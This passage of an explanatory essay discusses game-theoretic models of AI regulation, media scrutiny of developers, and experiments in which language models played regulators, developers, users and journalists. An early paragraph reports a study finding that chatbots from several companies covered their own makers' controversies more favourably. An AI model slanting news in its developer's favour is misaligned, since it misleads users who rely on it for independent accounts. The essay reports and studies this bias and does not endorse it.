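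Bias towards particular companies is more damaging, because a favoured developer could cheat without losing customers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) argues that journalists can uncover harms that conflict with corporate goals because, unlike company researchers, they are structurally independent. Chatbots that summarise the news lack this independence. In *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), researchers asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to treat their own makers' controversies more favourably than other models did. The difference appeared only in statistical tests over many answers, so an ordinary user would probably not notice it.

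Conflicting reports would make it harder for the media to get developers to build safe AI, because a user who treats contradictory reports as noise is no better informed than one who follows random media. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave open how users should combine sources that disagree about a product's safety.

### How companies respond to bad publicity

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues support their mechanism with three cases. Google adjusted its AI search summaries after one of them suggested putting glue on pizza. Apple made its review of Siri recordings opt-in after *The Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to them. OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped former employees from criticising it after *Vox* exposed them. All three are successes, so they show that publicity can work but not how often it does.

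In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested facial-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii after an audit had publicly named these companies for errors that varied with gender and skin type. The three had reduced their overall error by between 5.7% and 8.3%. For comparison, products from Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. The auditors did not choose the companies at random, but the contrast is what one would expect if publicity changed behaviour.

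The improvement was narrow, however. According to *Saving Face* (2020), Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities on gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them, and still had large disparities on other tasks. In the media models, a developer is either safe or unsafe, so it cannot fix only what reporters check.

Broader evidence is less encouraging. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents reported in the media. Editors of the incident database had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only 3% of these were official, proactive responses from the companies responsible. Those few promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned. However, companies may fix a product without announcing it.

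Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to US investors before and afterwards. Only 1% led to a revision that referred to the specific incident. This measures disclosure rather than conduct, and some companies did act. The robotaxi firm Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, so these cases don't show what the press would achieve alone, as in the second model.

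### Harm to people who are not users

Users in the second model read the news to protect themselves. If an unsafe product served its users as well as a safe one and harmed only other people, users who adopted blindly would earn 0.4 every time. Paying for accurate media would reduce that payoff, so nobody would do it, and developers would have no reason to be safe. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out wider harms such as copyright violations, biased decisions about minorities and political polarisation.

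The incidents that Richards and colleagues studied harmed members of the public going about ordinary activities in 39% of cases and users in 35%, with some overlap. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. They suggest that harms to the public rarely give any one person a claim against the company.

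People sometimes abandon a product over harm to others. On 28 February 2026, after OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of Defense, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day (Ekpotu, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, 2026). That day, the most downloaded app in the US was its rival Claude, made by Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its safeguards for military use (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reworked the contract to add protections against the surveillance of Americans, including a ban on using the company's technology on commercially acquired data (Fortune, 2026).

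This is close to the model's soft regulation, except that the users who left didn't need to protect themselves from a faulty product. Their influence is hard to separate from that of other critics, and the pressure may not have lasted, since 9to5Mac described Claude's time at the top of the App Store as brief.

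## What happened when language models played the regulation games

There is little data yet on how different rules for AI work in practice, so the predictions in the last two sections are hard to check. In two of the four papers, Krellner and his co-authors instead compared predictions with how large language models played the roles. The three-player experiment is in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, a preprint from April 2025. The four-player experiment, which includes the media, is in the paper by Balabanova and colleagues.

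The three-player experiments were designed mainly to observe how language-model agents behave in such a game, to compare their choices with the theory, and to learn how AI agents might respond if organisations used them to help draft rules for AI.

Krellner is one of 18 authors on each paper, and no available source credits him with the language-model work. Alessio Buscemi, Daniele Proverbio and Paolo Bova share first authorship of the three-player paper. Buscemi and Proverbio are also listed first on the software paper, which Krellner did not co-write. Both regulation papers came out of the AI Governance Modelling workshop, according to their acknowledgements.

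### From payoff table to prompt

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software that lets language models play games with each other. A researcher writes a prompt template and a configuration file that lists the players, the language model, the number of rounds and the payoffs. In each round, the program fills in the template with these details for each player and sends it to the model as a separate request.

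In the four-player game, the prompt contains a short description of the AI industry, the player's role, 16 lines with everyone's payoffs for each combination of choices, and instructions to maximise rewards and output only the choice. The program then looks up the payoffs. If more rounds follow, it adds the choices to a history that appears in later prompts.

Every player chooses between "Option A" and "Option B", because a word like "trust" could influence a model by itself. But the prompt that Balabanova and colleagues print doesn't define the options, so a model has to work out their meaning from the payoffs. Option A means enforcing, building safe AI, adopting and investigating. For three of the four roles, though, the opening description mentions the other choice first (the lenient regulator, the hasty developer and the user who rejects AI). A model that matched Option A to whichever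 choice came first would get those three roles backwards, and the published results cannot rule this out.

In each three-player game, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral AI's Mistral Large played all the roles, and the players could not communicate. Games lasted one or ten rounds. The risk factor ε was either −0.1, meaning unsafe AI slightly harmed users, or 0.2, meaning it was a fifth as useful as safe AI. Enforcement cost 0.5 or 5, and the reward for catching offenders varied.

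Some versions let users choose conditional trust, which means they adopt only if the regulator enforces. Players choose without seeing each other's choices, so the condition is built into the payoffs. A user who picks conditional trust gets nothing if the regulator is idle.

### Single rounds

The main outcomes of the one-round games were these:

| Version | Theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
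| no conditional trust, cost 0.5 | adoption if ε > 0, mostly of unsafe AI at low rewards; otherwise refusal | mostly refusal; some trust and safety at ε = 0.2 | close to GPT-4o |
| no conditional trust, cost 5 | adoption of unsafe AI if ε > 0; otherwise refusal | mostly refusal | trust, safety and enforcement |
| conditional trust, cost 0.5 | trust, safety and enforcement | trust, safety and enforcement | refusal, unsafe AI, idle regulators |
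| conditional trust, cost 5 | some adoption if ε > 0; otherwise refusal | mostly trust and safety, with some defection | refusal, unsafe AI, idle regulators |

Conditional trust made GPT-4o more trusting and Mistral Large less so. With cheap enforcement, only GPT-4o did what the theory predicts.

However, both outcomes are equilibria of that game, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice. In the safe outcome, developers don't switch because they would be fined, and regulators don't switch because they would lose income from adoption. If users refuse, a safe developer and an enforcing regulator each lose 0.5, and a user who switches to conditional trust gains nothing while regulators are idle. The evolutionary calculation favours the safe outcome because populations move between states over time, a process that a single answer from a language model doesn't involve.

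Some other choices lowered the player's own payoff. Without conditional trust and with ε = 0.2, a user who adopts earns 4 from safe AI and 0.8 from unsafe AI, while one who refuses earns nothing. GPT-4o users still mostly refused when the cost of enforcement was high, although that cost is not part of their payoffs. As a regulator, Mistral Large enforced at a cost of 5 when users always adopted and developers were mostly safe, which gave it −1 instead of the 4 it would have earned by not enforcing.

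### Ten rounds and personalities

When the same three players met for ten rounds, GPT-4o developers and regulators mostly cooperated at first but less as the game went on. GPT-4o users trusted little throughout. In Mistral Large's games, trust, safety and enforcement dipped in the early rounds and then recovered. This recovery contrasts with the model's refusals in single-round games with conditional trust.

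The paper suggests that repetition reduces the influence of training data, at least for GPT-4o, so that its choices depend mainly on the payoffs. But repetition also changes the game, so ten rounds of play are not equivalent to ten steps of evolution. Players who meet again can reward or punish each other, whereas the theory's players meet once and then compare payoffs with others in their own group.

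The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality: a risk-averse or risk-taking user, an aggressive or cooperative developer, or a lenient or strict regulator. They tested these personalities only in one-round games with conditional trust, low enforcement costs and ε = −0.1. With both language models, in most settings, users refused to adopt, developers built unsafe AI and regulators stayed idle. The exceptions included games with risk-taking users, who sometimes adopted even though the other players defected.

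Without personalities, GPT-4o had favoured trust and safety in the same game. A one-sentence description of a single player was enough to reverse that.

### Adding the media

The four-player games lasted one round, and the players had no personalities. Media players investigated when a correct recommendation could gain them enough reputation. When they could gain no reputation, a larger penalty for errors made them investigate more. Both effects are in the direction the theory predicts. GPT-4o investigated more often than Mistral Large.

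When the media watched developers, developers mostly built safe AI and regulators never enforced, again as predicted. In the printed prompt, the regulator earns at least 2.8 more with Option B, which means staying idle, whatever the others do. A model could therefore match the prediction for regulators just by comparing eight pairs of numbers.

When the media watched regulators, the regulators still mostly stayed idle and developers were less safe. Balabanova and colleagues count this as a departure from the theory, but whether it is one depends on the cost of enforcement. Their main four-player calculations use a cost of 0.5, whereas the payoffs in the printed prompt imply a cost of 5, which exceeds the regulator's income of 4. If these runs also used 5, the theory would predict idle regulators too.

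There is a similar doubt about why users always adopted. Balabanova and colleagues say it was because even unsafe AI had a positive payoff, with ε = 0.2. But in the printed prompt, a user who adopts unsafe AI on a bad recommendation loses 0.2, which corresponds to ε = −0.1. Either the example comes from a different run or the explanation is wrong.

### What a match with the theory is worth

The theory's frequencies are shares of time in populations whose members copy each other. The language models had no population to copy, so their frequencies measure only how often the same model picked an option when asked repeatedly.

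The three-player paper defends the comparison on the grounds that language models are random too, but their randomness has a different source. In the theory, copying is partly random, but small payoff advantages add up over many steps. A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, and nothing accumulates between separate games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Han co-wrote, takes a stricter view and points out that games between prompted models are not samples from an evolutionary population.

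The language models' choices are weak evidence for or against the game-theoretic predictions, because a model can reach the predicted choice by reading the payoff table and may miss it by misreading the table.

The paper suggests that the mismatches arose because GPT-4o and Mistral Large absorbed real attitudes from their training data, such as users' limited trust in AI and doubts about regulators. It presents this as a hypothesis to be tested but does not test it. It also argues that the game was too new for the models to have learned the answers. However, the preprint that defined the game had been online for about a year, so this depends on when each model's training data ended.

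Language models can recognize a game even when it is retold as a story. Buscemi and colleagues turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a story about plane-crash survivors who decide whether to hunt together. The models cooperated as much as before and, when asked, correctly identified the game. It was therefore impossible to tell whether they were inclined to cooperate or were reproducing patterns from training text about the game.

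### Newer models in similar games

GPT-4o and Mistral Large are now several generations old. It is unconfirmed whether the 2026 journal version of the four-player paper changed the experiment, but its abstract in Stirling's record is identical to the preprint's, including the mention of the language-model simulations.

Later studies give reason to doubt that the 2025 results would hold under even small variations. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied all payoffs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves a player's best choice in each round unchanged. GPT-4o acted more selfishly as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large acted more selfishly as they grew. With the smallest payoffs and a Vietnamese prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to treat penalties as rewards to maximise.

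Newer models can still fail to respond to what is at stake. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half, and exactly 120 units in total, an average of 20 each, when p is above one half.

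Four of the models paid about 20 at every positive level of risk. When there was no risk at all and paying was pure loss, the average payments were these:

| Model | Standard prompt | Neutral wording, own payoff stated as the only goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

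Neutral wording alone made little difference, so the change in most models' behaviour came from the stated goal. When asked, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna also mostly identified correctly which strategy earned more at a given risk, yet they paid nearly the same amount at low and high risk. Cooperation in a regulation game could likewise be a habit rather than a response to fines or rewards.

Huynh and colleagues also added imitation, which the 2025 experiments lacked. They measured what each model earned in mixed groups and used those payoffs in the standard imitation equations. In a population of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to its partners, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30, it favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The language models did not copy one another, but the procedure does test how selection would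 affect their behaviour. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) takes a related approach in which models write whole strategies, which then compete and spread in large populations.

### Standing in for people and institutions

In the study closest to the regulation games, Pham and colleagues had language models play companies in an AI race. Unsafe development is faster and earns more each round, but it raises the winner's risk of losing everything. Pham and colleagues first checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. The evolutionary theory predicts 99.2% unsafe choices at low risk and 1.9% at high risk, but the model made no unsafe choices at any risk level when the prompt described the game as a technology race.

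Pham and colleagues then compared seven newer models with 340 human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54% of the time, but their patterns of play differed. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the people. It could not assign 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's games to any of them. All of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two patterns. People responded mainly to the opponent's last move, while several models responded more to the level of risk or to who was ahead.

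A language model can therefore match an average without reproducing how people decide. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for using models in place of people. The test scenarios must not be in the model's training data, and the model's errors must not distort the quantity researchers want to estimate. Even small errors can distort it if they vary with the factor under study. For example, when GPT-4o played the users, it refused AI more when enforcement was expensive, although the cost of enforcement did not affect users' payoffs. If people would not do the same, the experiment would misestimate how enforcement costs affect trust.

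Language models can also produce effects that people do not show. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison of models with 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but their answers also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Hullman and colleagues recommend using unadjusted simulations to explore ideas, and combining model answers with human data to test hypotheses.

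Researchers could collect such data on AI users in an ordinary experiment. Data on regulators and developers would be harder to collect, because these are organisations in which many people decide under laws, budgets and political pressure. Volunteers who play a regulator for an hour would show how individuals respond to the payoffs. To calibrate a simulated agency, researchers would need records of when real agencies enforced their rules and what it cost them.
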